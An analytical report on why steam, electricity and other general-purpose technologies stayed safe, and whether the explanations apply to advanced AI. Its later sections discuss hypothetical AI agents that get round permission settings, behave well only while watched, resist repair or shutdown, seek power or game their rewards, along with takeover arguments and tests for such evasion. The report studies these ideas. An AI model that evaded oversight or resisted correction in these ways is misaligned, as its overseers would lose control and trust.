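# Why past general-purpose technologies stayed safe: rival causal explanations and whether they apply to advanced AI

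## The safety record and the technologies it covers

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The usual examples are steam power, electricity, the combustion engine, computing and the internet. Each did a great deal of harm as it spread, from boiler explosions to car crashes to computer worms. Their safety record is that none of them caused human extinction or permanently took control of human affairs away from people.

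The safety record matters now because artificial intelligence (AI) looks like the next general-purpose technology. If several technologies that remade the economy all proved survivable, that may be evidence that advanced AI will be too, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most cognitive work and can act with little supervision. The strength of that evidence depends on why the earlier technologies stayed safe, and nobody has settled that.

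### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists devised the category of general-purpose technologies to explain growth. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists three defining features: wide use, continued technical improvement, and a capacity to enable innovation in the sectors that adopt them. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) describes how the standard examples fit. Steam replaced human, animal and natural power in mines, textile mills and transport. Electricity lit homes and workplaces cheaply, the combustion engine let machinery run without a fixed grid, and microelectronics changed the speed and scale of computation.

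Leading to further invention is the mark that separates these technologies from products that are merely popular. Cheap microchips gave rise to the video-game industry, whose demands led to the graphics processor, which other industries then adopted for their own computing. Deep learning, the method of layered artificial neural networks behind current AI, became practical partly because those processors existed. Klinger and colleagues checked deep learning itself against the marks by sorting about 134,000 computer science papers. They found that deep learning research had grown fast, spread into new fields and had an impact there. This evidence about research from 2018 fits what the economists expected, though it shows little about the use of deep learning in factories and offices.

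None of the three defining features of a general-purpose technology concerns danger. A technology qualifies by its role in the economy, even if it could kill everyone. So calling AI a general-purpose technology gives us reason to expect it to be safe only if whatever kept the earlier ones safe tends to accompany those features.

### What has to be explained

This report examines why past general-purpose technologies have not caused an irrecoverable outcome, meaning harm after which humanity could not repair the damage or regain control. They count as safe in this sense despite the serious harm they have done. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Outdoor air pollution, much of it from engines, furnaces and power stations that burn fuel, kills several million. Burning coal, oil and gas is the main cause of the rise in average global temperature since the late nineteenth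 century, which now exceeds one degree Celsius.

"Safe" is therefore an ambiguous word here. In *What does it mean for AI to be "safe"?*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, tries to define it with a four-level scale.

| Level | How safe | Usual treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | General ban | The most dangerous pathogens, the most destructive weapons |
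| 2 | Safe only in very careful hands | Trained professionals only | Running a power plant, flying an airliner |
| 3 | Safe short of recklessness or malice | Open to anyone, perhaps with a licence | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs |
| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | No special measures | Many household goods |

Most general-purpose technologies have uses at several levels. Electricity, for example, needs professionals at the power station but can be used by anyone at a kitchen socket. The safety record therefore does not place steam or electricity as a whole at level 4. Crawford adds that a level describes a technology together with the law and culture around it, so the level given to cars partly reflects driving tests and traffic police. If that is right, the safety record may be due as much to the societies that used the machines as to the machines themselves.

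Crawford's scale measures how much care a technology requires, while the safety record concerns how bad the worst result can be when care fails. A reckless driver can kill a busload of people, but the damage stops there. For a technology whose worst case is irrecoverable, a level 2 grade would be alarming, because the professionals would have to be careful enough every time.

The same scale clears up some confusion about whether AI is safe. On the most pessimistic view, as Crawford describes it, AI is at level 1, since even the most carefully designed system would take over. At level 2 or 3, a person who thinks trained developers can avoid the known pitfalls is correct to call AI safe, and a person worried about terrorists is also correct to call it dangerous. Neither has addressed whether humanity could recover from the failure they have in mind.

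### How the list of members changes the record

The list of general-purpose technologies varies by source and can extend beyond the usual five examples. The National Science Board also includes the factory system and chemical engineering. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define the class by technical characteristics rather than effects on the whole economy, and they accept that marginal cases may stay uncertain. According to Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*, the economist Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear power as a general-purpose technology and thought it would not have developed without military procurement.

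People who cite the safety record usually leave out nuclear weapons. Economists' criteria for a general-purpose technology justify this, since other industries don't use warheads. But nuclear power and nuclear weapons come from the same body of knowledge, so a list that includes only nuclear power keeps the part with the better record. Adding the weapons would not break the safety record, because they have not led to an irrecoverable outcome so far, but it would make the record look more like one that could have turned out badly.

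Engines that burn fossil fuel raise a different doubt: a technology can appear safe for a century while its worst effect builds up. For most of these engines' history, hardly anyone counted climate warming as a harm. An observer in 1900 listing the harms of steam would have included burst boilers and coal smoke but missed warming, the largest. Engines still count as safe because warming has not ended humanity or removed people from control, but that could change.

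Only survivors can compile such a list, and this selection bias also affects how much we can conclude from the record.

### The argument from past technologies to AI

The best-known case for seeing AI as continuous with these technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool like electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their enormous effects. The prediction is that AI will change the economy over decades, that people and organisations will stay in control, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. The prescription is that society should treat AI as a tool it can keep control of without drastic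 policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product, people and firms adopt it, and organisations and laws adjust around it. Benefits and harms arise mostly in those later stages, where people have many chances to intervene, so progress in the laboratory can be very fast while its effects on society are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies, such as electricity, for established patterns to apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise.

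In the same essay they write that AI risk has no useful reference class, that is, no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability, as insurers do with car accidents. They can still argue from history, because an account of how electricity spread can be applied to AI without treating electricity as one of a sample of harmless inventions. But the safety record alone gives their case only limited support. Their case depends mainly on the mechanisms that made past technologies safe, and on whether the same conditions hold for advanced AI.

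Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, mostly to correct misreadings of their earlier argument. They claim only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They deny having sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and classed AI as normal. They do not use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and they point out that some harmful effects of chatbots on their users surprised most observers. They think many of the limits on what AI systems can do lie outside the systems, in institutions and the physical world, so an AI that improved its own design would still face them.

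The guide also splits the thesis into an economic half and a safety half. The economic half rests on barriers to adoption, and the safety half rests on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can coherently accept one half and reject the other. Good evidence that AI is changing the economy slowly would therefore leave much of the safety question unanswered.

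They also concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. The original essay also sets military AI aside as a subject that needs its own analysis. This excludes the same sort of case as the omission of nuclear weapons from the list of past technologies.

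Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to cause harms like those of industrialisation, such as inequality and bad working conditions, as well as surveillance and the erosion of democracy. Their essay draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risk, in which an AI system openly takes over, and accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political structures. They think accumulative risks are serious but unlikely to be existential. Climate change is the closest parallel in the record so far, but its eventual outcome is also the least clear of any item in the record.

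### The reply that AI belongs elsewhere

The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, framed the dispute as whether AI is an "alien mind" for which comparisons with past technologies fail, or is similar enough to those technologies for their history to serve as a guide.

Some critics argue that the average safety record of past technologies can't forecast the safety of AI, because "technology" covers things as different as ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which share little beyond extending what people can do. AI could as easily be classed with weapons, or with minds more capable than our own, and each class would suggest a different future. The usual reply is that a broad class is the sensible default for something unprecedented, since narrower classes contain fewer cases and make it easier to pick one that suits a preferred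 conclusion. This reply has some force against someone who has decided in advance that AI is a weapon, but less against someone who identifies a particular feature of AI that earlier technologies lacked and explains why it matters for safety.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about recursive self-improvement. The group expects this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to overcome the obstacles on which the "normal" view relies. It also thinks AI is already abnormal in how it enters working life. Because AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, a lawyer can give it work much as they would give work to a paralegal, without the rebuilding that factories needed to profit from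 electric motors.

The AI Futures Project also objects to relying on past frequencies at all. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" held that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The base-raters were wrong. One example chosen in hindsight cannot show which approach does better on average, and the group itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. Still, the growthers could point to a mechanism, and quiet previous years were not evidence against it.

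In November 2025, members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. They still disagree about whether such systems can arrive that fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building them will take long feedback from the real world, which would slow progress. Their opponents think that automated AI research could largely do without that feedback.

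So both sides accept that the safety of past technologies depended on certain conditions, and that AI could stop meeting them. They disagree about what those conditions were.

### Six explanations

Six candidates come up repeatedly, in this debate and around it.

- Past technologies had no goals, so they never chose actions to bring about an outcome or changed course to get round the people trying to stop them.
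- Their capability was bounded, so one device or one failure could do only limited damage.
- They spread slowly through firms, households and institutions, which gave people decades in which to adapt.
- Their failures were visible, so people could trace the cause and repair the design or the rules before the harm grew too large.
- They had human owners, identifiable people or organisations that controlled them, profited from them and answered for the harm.
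- Societies kept other means of doing the same jobs, so the loss of one technology was never the loss of everything.

All six explanations describe the past reasonably well, and the choice between them matters mainly because they have different implications for AI. If steam and electricity stayed safe because they spread slowly, then an AI system that pursues goals of its own may still be manageable, provided that hospitals, armies and power companies adopt it gradually. If they stayed safe because they had no goals, gradual adoption might only give such a system more time to prepare.

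The choice also determines which precautions help, and some of them conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and they consider open release of AI models one way to build it. They acknowledge that open release could also make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one is ever built.

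## Why the record alone cannot pick out its cause

Steam engines had no goals, and each could do only limited damage. They took decades to spread, their failures were easy to notice, they had owners, and horses and water wheels could still do much of the work. Nearly all of this is also true of electricity and the other usual examples. When several possible causes are always present together, nobody can separate their effects by looking at the outcome, a problem known as confounding. If every patient who takes a new drug also spends a week in bed, nobody can tell whether the drug or the rest cured them, and studying a thousand more such patients wouldn't help.

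All six explanations therefore predict the same safety record.

### How evidence separates explanations

Bayes' rule sets out how far a piece of evidence should move belief between rival explanations. It starts with the probability given to each explanation before the evidence arrives, and multiplies this by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Dividing by the total for all the explanations makes the results add up to one:

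P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) / P(evidence)

Suppose bounded capability and lack of goals are the only two candidates, and each starts at 0.5. Suppose also that past technologies had a 0.95 probability of staying safe under either explanation. (All the probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.) After seeing the safety record, the probability of bounded capability is

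0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

The record leaves the odds between the rival explanations unchanged. Adding railways and telephones wouldn't change them either, because each new case multiplies both sides of the odds by the same number. A longer list could make us more confident that something kept these technologies safe, but not more confident about what it was.

A technology that had one feature without the other would be more useful. Imagine one that pursued goals but could do only limited damage, and that stayed safe. If bounded capability is the right explanation, this result was likely, say 0.95. If lack of goals is the right explanation, the technology was missing the thing that kept the others safe, so its safety would be a surprise, say 0.3. The probability of bounded capability then rises to

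0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.76

If the same technology had caused an irrecoverable outcome, the two probabilities would have been 0.05 and 0.7, and the probability of the bounded-capability explanation would have fallen to about 0.07. With these numbers, the disaster is much stronger evidence than the success, but people might not survive to use it.

### Mill's method of difference

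Imagining a technology with goals is an attempt to use the method of difference, which the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic*. The method requires two cases that match in every respect except the one under study. If the outcomes differ, that respect explains why.

Mill thought that history almost never supplies such a pair. His example was the question of whether protective tariffs make a nation rich. To settle it by this method, we would need two nations with the same resources, people, habits and laws, one with a high tariff and one without. Mill called the idea of finding them absurd, because two nations alike in everything else would have the same tariff too. If two nations have different tariffs, some earlier difference between them led to that, and it could also affect their wealth.

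Technologies have the same problem. Governments have a reason to own and guard anything that can destroy a city, and to keep it from spreading, so a technology that lacks bounded capability will also tend to have unusual owners and spread in unusual ways. The cases closest to Mill's pair are those in which one of the six features was plainly missing.

| Case | Missing feature | How it was missing |
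|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bounded capability | One weapon can destroy a city |
| Self-spreading computer worms | Slow diffusion | The fastest reached most of their targets within minutes |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Visible failure | The damage built up unnoticed in the upper atmosphere |
| Systems with shared flaws | Redundancy | One fault can disable a system and its backup together |

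None of these cases has led to an irrecoverable outcome so far, but that does not rule out the four features as causes of safety. By Mill's reasoning, when an effect can have several causes, finding it without one of them shows only that the effect sometimes occurs without that cause. The cause may still have contributed wherever it was present, so slow diffusion could have mattered a great deal for steam even though worms spread very fast. Worms could mostly damage only computers and whatever depended on them, so bounded capability may have kept people safe in that case.

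The table also simplifies the cases. People who write worms usually hide, so a worm often lacks both slow diffusion and an accountable owner. None of the four cases involved a technology with goals of its own, so the table cannot test the first explanation.

Comparing the safe technologies with each other doesn't solve this problem. Mill's method of agreement relies on finding the one circumstance that all instances of an effect share, but steam, electricity and computing share nearly all six features. Even if they shared only one, the inference would depend on the assumption that each effect has a single cause, which Mill admitted he had made to keep his account of the methods simple. He thought this assumption was about as far from the truth as it could be in social matters, because prosperity or security always comes from many causes working at once.

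His remedy was to work out from general principles what each cause tends to do, and then check the result against history. His principles for nations concerned human motives and actions, and a study of technologies would also include those of engineering. For example, an engineer can show, without looking at past explosions, that a bursting boiler releases only the energy stored in its hot water and steam, and the history of boilers then confirms that limit.

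### Dangerous technologies that left the sample

Confounding would be a problem even with a complete list of past technologies, and our list is incomplete. People stop using some dangerous technologies, and governments ban others or keep them for their armed forces. The rest become the familiar examples of general-purpose technology, partly because their harms were tolerable enough for wide use to continue.

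This is a form of survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the survivors of a process as typical of everything that entered it. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged a hundred who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is hardly evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already lived to a hundred. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and found that all ten reached a hundred, the result would have been impressive.

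Judging the safety of general-purpose technologies by steam, electricity and the internet is like estimating life expectancy from centenarians, because both samples are selected by outcome. A fairer test would be to list all the powerful technologies in development at some past date and follow each one, including those that later became weapons or became illegal.

The fairer test would still show no irrecoverable outcome, since no banned or military technology has caused one either. But this bias may still hide part of the reason there hasn't been one. Suppose seven of ten powerful technologies were fairly harmless, and the other three stayed safe only because governments banned or tightly restricted them. Someone who looked only at the seven would conclude that powerful technologies tend to be safe without special measures, which would be badly wrong for the other three.

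Bans are also hardest to impose on general-purpose technologies. Few businesses lose much when a government outlaws nerve gas, but a technology used across most of the economy has customers everywhere who would object to a ban. If bans account for part of humanity's good safety record, a new general-purpose technology may not benefit from them.

### Histories that nobody could look back on

The other selection effect is that people can examine the record only if humanity has survived, so they will never find human extinction in it, however likely extinction was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record an unreliable guide to the most destructive events. The paper defines the "anthropic shadow" as the set of catastrophes so severe or so recent that we could not have existed to observe them.

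They illustrate it with a model of a single catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. P is the probability that it happens during some period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. Given that we exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened in our past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that people survive one is Q = 0.1, then out of 1,000 copies of the Earth, the volcano erupts on 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People are also alive on the 500 Earths with no eruption. So 550 Earths have observers, and only 50 of them, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

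The gap grows as survival becomes less likely. When Q is zero, every surviving observer finds a clean record, whatever P was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe us out. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that particle colliders could not set off a catastrophic change in the vacuum of space, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival should not reassure us, since we could not have observed anything else.

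Their paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It mentions AI as a man-made risk, but notes that deep history generally provides little statistical information about such risks. The argument is easy to extend to technology, because however dangerous past inventions were, anyone alive to discuss them would observe that none had ended humanity.

Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow makes no difference to how we should estimate risks. In his version of the volcano case, Jack lives on an Earth that has survived many generations, and Jill lives on Mars, where no eruption can threaten her. Both study the same history of eruptions on Earth and find no fatal one. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, while Jack could not have. But they have the same evidence about the volcano, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion. What Jack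 should believe depends on the evidence he has, even if he couldn't have had different evidence.

The mathematics supports this. Suppose a planet has gone through n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor is the chance that the planet survived all k eruptions. It doesn't contain P, so it multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis about P by the same amount and cancels when we compare them. The remaining formula is the ordinary one for estimating a coin's bias from a run of tosses. The general model in Ćirković and colleagues' own paper includes a similar factor.

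The factor of 5.5 correctly describes how far the record understates a known risk, but survivors should not multiply the rate they observe by 5.5 to estimate an unknown one. If we already know that eruptions have a probability P of one in two per period, we should expect survivors to find them in only one period in eleven. But a planet with that P would survive each period with probability 0.55, and would last twenty periods only about once in 156,000 tries. With P at one in eleven, it would last that long about 18 percent of the time. Long survival is therefore strong evidence of low risk, and Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias in the record. He calls the anthropic-shadow argument a kind of base-rate neglect because it includes the bias but omits the evidence from survival.

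Thomas's case depends on the contestable premise that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when those chances affect how many observers exist. Eli Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers tested its conclusion against rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence. One commenter, trammell, considered a world that could last at most two years, with a yearly extinction risk equally likely to be one half or one tenth. For someone alive in the second year, the two main theories both give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that with two planets instead of one, the probabilities differ slightly, at about 0.36 and 0.39. Finnveden thought the gap could never become very large without an odd restriction on which observers to count, and trammell attributed it to a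 separate puzzle about how long humanity is likely to last.

Thomas has the stronger argument, so the safety record is some evidence that past technologies were not very dangerous. The probability that five general-purpose technologies all stayed safe is about 0.77 if each had a 0.95 chance of staying safe, and about 0.33 if each had only a 0.8 chance and humanity was lucky. If these two views start out equally likely, the record raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to about 0.70. That still leaves a 30 percent chance that the good record owes a lot to luck.

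Even if Thomas were wrong, the anthropic shadow would affect only part of the safety record. People who had permanently lost control of their affairs could still be alive to know it, so our existence does not guarantee that such a loss never happened. The shadow also does not affect evidence from outside the record. Ćirković and colleagues point out that astronomers can estimate the risk of a black hole hitting the Earth from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on the Earth's survival. The engineer's calculation about the boiler does not rely on past survival either.

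### Whether anyone can test the claim that AI is different

If the record cannot settle which feature mattered, people who worry about AI have to argue that AI lacks some feature that kept earlier technologies safe. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) objects that such arguments cannot be refuted, because whenever a sceptic cites a reassuring precedent, a believer in large risks can imagine a future system too powerful for the comparison to hold.

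AgentMa gives three examples of how a believer in AI risk answers contrary evidence. Societies controlled coerced populations for millennia, but the believer replies that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly optimise for anything, but the believer expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find something to optimise and ways around any obstacle. Current AI systems show no recursive self-improvement, but the believer says a more advanced system would get past whatever prevents it. Each reply exempts the future system from the evidence, and nothing about present systems can count against the claim. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5.

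AgentMa also argues that philosophical predictions have a poor track record. Scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output. If we can't agree on the causes of past events, AgentMa argues, we should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone.

This argument has some merit. By Bayes' rule, evidence cannot support or weaken a claim that gives every possible observation the same probability as its rival does, and the bare claim that "AI is different" comes close to this. But the argument about slavery and the internet also counts against the reassuring side. People with full archives disagree about just this sort of cause, and the sceptic needs some view of what caused the safety record to apply it to AI. Luci, a commenter on the original Substack version of *But AI is Different* who claims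 to be an autonomous AI agent, similarly argues that putting an unprecedented system into a class with past technologies is no better supported than taking it out, and that we should therefore be very uncertain. Luci adds that when one possible outcome is far worse than the others, wide uncertainty is usually a reason for caution.

Another commenter, Vivek S, replied that some questions have to be answered with conceptual argument. Vivek thinks the history of other technologies is a fairly good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human-level cognitive work. In Vivek's view, AI has a much clearer way of doing that than electricity or television had, so their not having done it is weak evidence about AI. Vivek accepts that conceptual thinking often goes wrong but sees no good alternative for the question of whether powerful AI could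 take control away from people.

This reply is right about where conceptual argument is needed, but those arguments still need to be tested. A claim that AI is different becomes testable once it specifies which feature differs, how that feature would cause harm, and what we should see if the claim is false. AgentMa's example of recursive self-improvement can be tested this way, because people can measure whether AI speeds up AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research at the leading companies, so the reassuring observation is already dated.

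The claim that AI is different because it pursues goals can be tested. Researchers can give a system a task, block the obvious route, and see whether it stops or tries to get around the people who blocked it. If increasingly capable systems reliably stopped when told to, even when they had no sign that they were being tested, that would count against the claim that their goals make them dangerous. For example, if the claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and this result has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, seeing the result would lower the claim's probability to 0.2.

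Other claimed differences would need other evidence:

- Against the claim that AI can do unbounded damage, it would count if the strongest systems, in realistic exercises with real tools, kept failing to cause harm that spread beyond one site.
- Against the claim that AI spreads too fast for people to adapt, it would count if firms took many years to trust new systems with important decisions.
- Against the claim that its failures stay hidden, it would count if auditors consistently found flaws that other researchers had deliberately planted.
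- Against the claim that nobody would answer for its harm, it would count if courts could regularly trace the damage done by AI agents to a company and make it pay.
- Against the claim that AI leaves society without backups, it would count if hospitals and power companies could switch off their AI systems for a week and keep working.

A claim is hardest to test when it predicts a difference only in systems much more capable than any that exist. Good behaviour by present systems is then weak evidence against it, as AgentMa complains, but the person making the claim can still predict what should happen as systems approach that level. If goals make AI harder to control as it becomes more capable, each generation of systems should try to get round restrictions more often or more skilfully than the last. A long series of more capable systems without that trend would count against the claim. People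 who expect AI to remain a normal technology should also say what would count against their view, and Narayanan and Kapoor have partly done so by naming recursive self-improvement as a development that could prove them wrong.

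## Lack of goals

The lack-of-goals explanation is that past technologies stayed safe because they had no aims that could guide their failures or lead them to resist repair. A boiler bursts when the pressure inside it exceeds what its plates can hold, regardless of how many people are in the engine room, and it doesn't interfere when engineers fit thicker plates afterwards. An overloaded power grid may fail again in a new place, but it doesn't select that place because engineers aren't monitoring it.

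Engineers can therefore treat failure as a matter of chance. Suppose a boiler has a relief valve and an automatic cut-off. On any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pressure surges, the same chance that the valve is stuck, and the same chance that the cut-off is broken. If these faults are independent, all three coincide about once in 2.7 million years. Now suppose the safeguards were just as well made, but something inside the boiler wanted it to burst and could choose when to raise the pressure. It would only need a day when both safeguards were out, which comes about once in 2,700 years. If it could also break the cut-off, it would only need a day when the valve was stuck, which comes about once in three years.

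Joe Carlsmith draws the same contrast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". AI agents that sought power would work against people trying to stop them.

Lack of goals explains the record on accidents better than the record on misuse, because in war and crime people have always supplied the goals that the technology lacked. A bomber, for example, can choose to set off dynamite when a place is crowded. Still, defenders only had to outwit other people, whom police could arrest and governments could deter, and not the technology itself.

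Thermostats, animals and companies all pursue goals, and humanity has survived all of them. The simplest form of the explanation, that anything with a goal threatens humanity, is therefore wrong.

### Grades of goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and changes those actions when circumstances change. Systems vary widely in how goal-directed they are, and a fixed safeguard works much better against some than others.

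| Grade | Example | What it can do about a barrier | Does a fixed safeguard hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Thermostat | Repeat its one response | Yes |
| Program's objective | Chess program | Search a list of options that programmers fixed | Yes, if the safeguard is outside the list |
| Planning across situations | AI agent with a task and a computer | Look for a route that nobody listed | Not reliably |
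| Lasting aims of its own | AI agent that keeps an aim from one task to the next | Also wait, hide and prepare | Least reliably |

If someone opens a window, a thermostat can only run the heating for longer. A chess program can find moves that astonish its programmers, but it searches only among legal moves, so it doesn't consider actions outside the game, such as pulling out the plug.

This protection ends at the third grade. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a report overnight, and a permission setting blocks a file that the agent needs. The agent may stop and ask. It may also treat the setting as an obstacle and search for another copy of the file, or for a password that would let it change the setting. A task and a wide enough search for ways to complete it are enough to produce this behavior, even if the agent has no hostility to the company and no wish to survive.

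An agent with lasting goals would be harder to guard against because it could plan beyond its current task. It would have a reason to behave well while people were watching and to act on its goals when they stopped. It would also have a reason to resist repair, since a repair might change its goals.

How firmly a system holds a goal is separate from how widely it searches. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades firmness. A system scores 0 if it has no representation of a goal and only reacts, 1 if it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period. A system with a low score could still get around a barrier, even if it held the goal for only ten minutes.

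### Why many goals make power useful

The main reason for worrying about the upper grades is instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that gaining power and resources is the best way to achieve most objectives. For example, more money and more allies would help both a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to win an election, and neither can succeed if someone stops them from working. Turner applies this to the suggestion that people could simply turn off an AI that misbehaves. He argues that an AI smarter than any human can also think of that response and prepare for it.

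The argument for AI catastrophe assumes that AI systems will be goal-directed in a particular sense. Katja Grace (2022) doubts that they will be in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Grace thinks people use "goal-directed" in two senses. Businesses want systems that can take an objective and achieve it, but the argument requires something closer to a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. Such a system would have a reason to control anything that affected its score.

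Grace sees a long spectrum of goal-directedness, from a thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to a maximiser that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Much useful work may need only what Grace calls a weak pseudo-agent, which makes some outcome more likely without searching for novel ways to bring it about. A household robot built from a huge number of if-then reflexes might tidy up very reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy. If maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, buyers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

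Grace also points out that power is only worth seeking for goals that extend far enough into the future. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in getting better at chess.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, try to argue for AI x-risk without assuming that AI systems will be utility maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it. The danger then depends on how hard the objective is. Driving a car across town doesn't require unusual methods. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity currently can't must have found a new method, and they expect most such methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

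They expect people to keep asking for harder things, partly because of competition. For example, an AI that places advertisements to win an election has a harder job once the other party has one too. They also think an AI capable of taking over the world could do it within a year, so even a short-term goal, only a few years away, would be distant enough to make a takeover worthwhile. They admit that they rely on intuition, not a quantitative argument, to judge how difficult an objective must be before it becomes dangerous.

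Their reply deals with the tidying robot, which could never do anything its designers had not foreseen. It is less convincing when it infers that a system able to find new routes will find dangerous ones. A system that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove has found a new route, but that route can lie entirely within mathematics. The inference is more plausible when other people are the obstacle, as in an election or a war, because a new route may then be a new way to defeat them.

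Events since 2022 have also weakened one of Grace's hopes. Grace described a possible future in which most demand is for systems that transform an input in a known way, like the image generator DALL-E, and few systems try to bring about outcomes in the world. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a user's computer.

### How strong the thesis has to be

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals and denies that this is enough to show a serious risk of catastrophe. He separates three claims:

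- Power would help to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI agent with several goals might hold back in the same way.

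One defence of the strong claim is that training often produces the wrong goals. Thorstad discusses a simulated agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys, and where there were many it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand much more of what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

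The other defence is mathematical. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved theorems about an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power here means the agent's ability to do well at whatever goal it turns out to have, and the theorems show that an agent tends to have more power in states that give it more options.

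A simplified case shows why this bears on shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about which final state it ends up in. It can shut down, which is one final state, or enter a room that offers three others. If four different rewards are assigned to these states at random, each state is equally likely to get the highest one, so the agent would avoid shutdown three times out of four.

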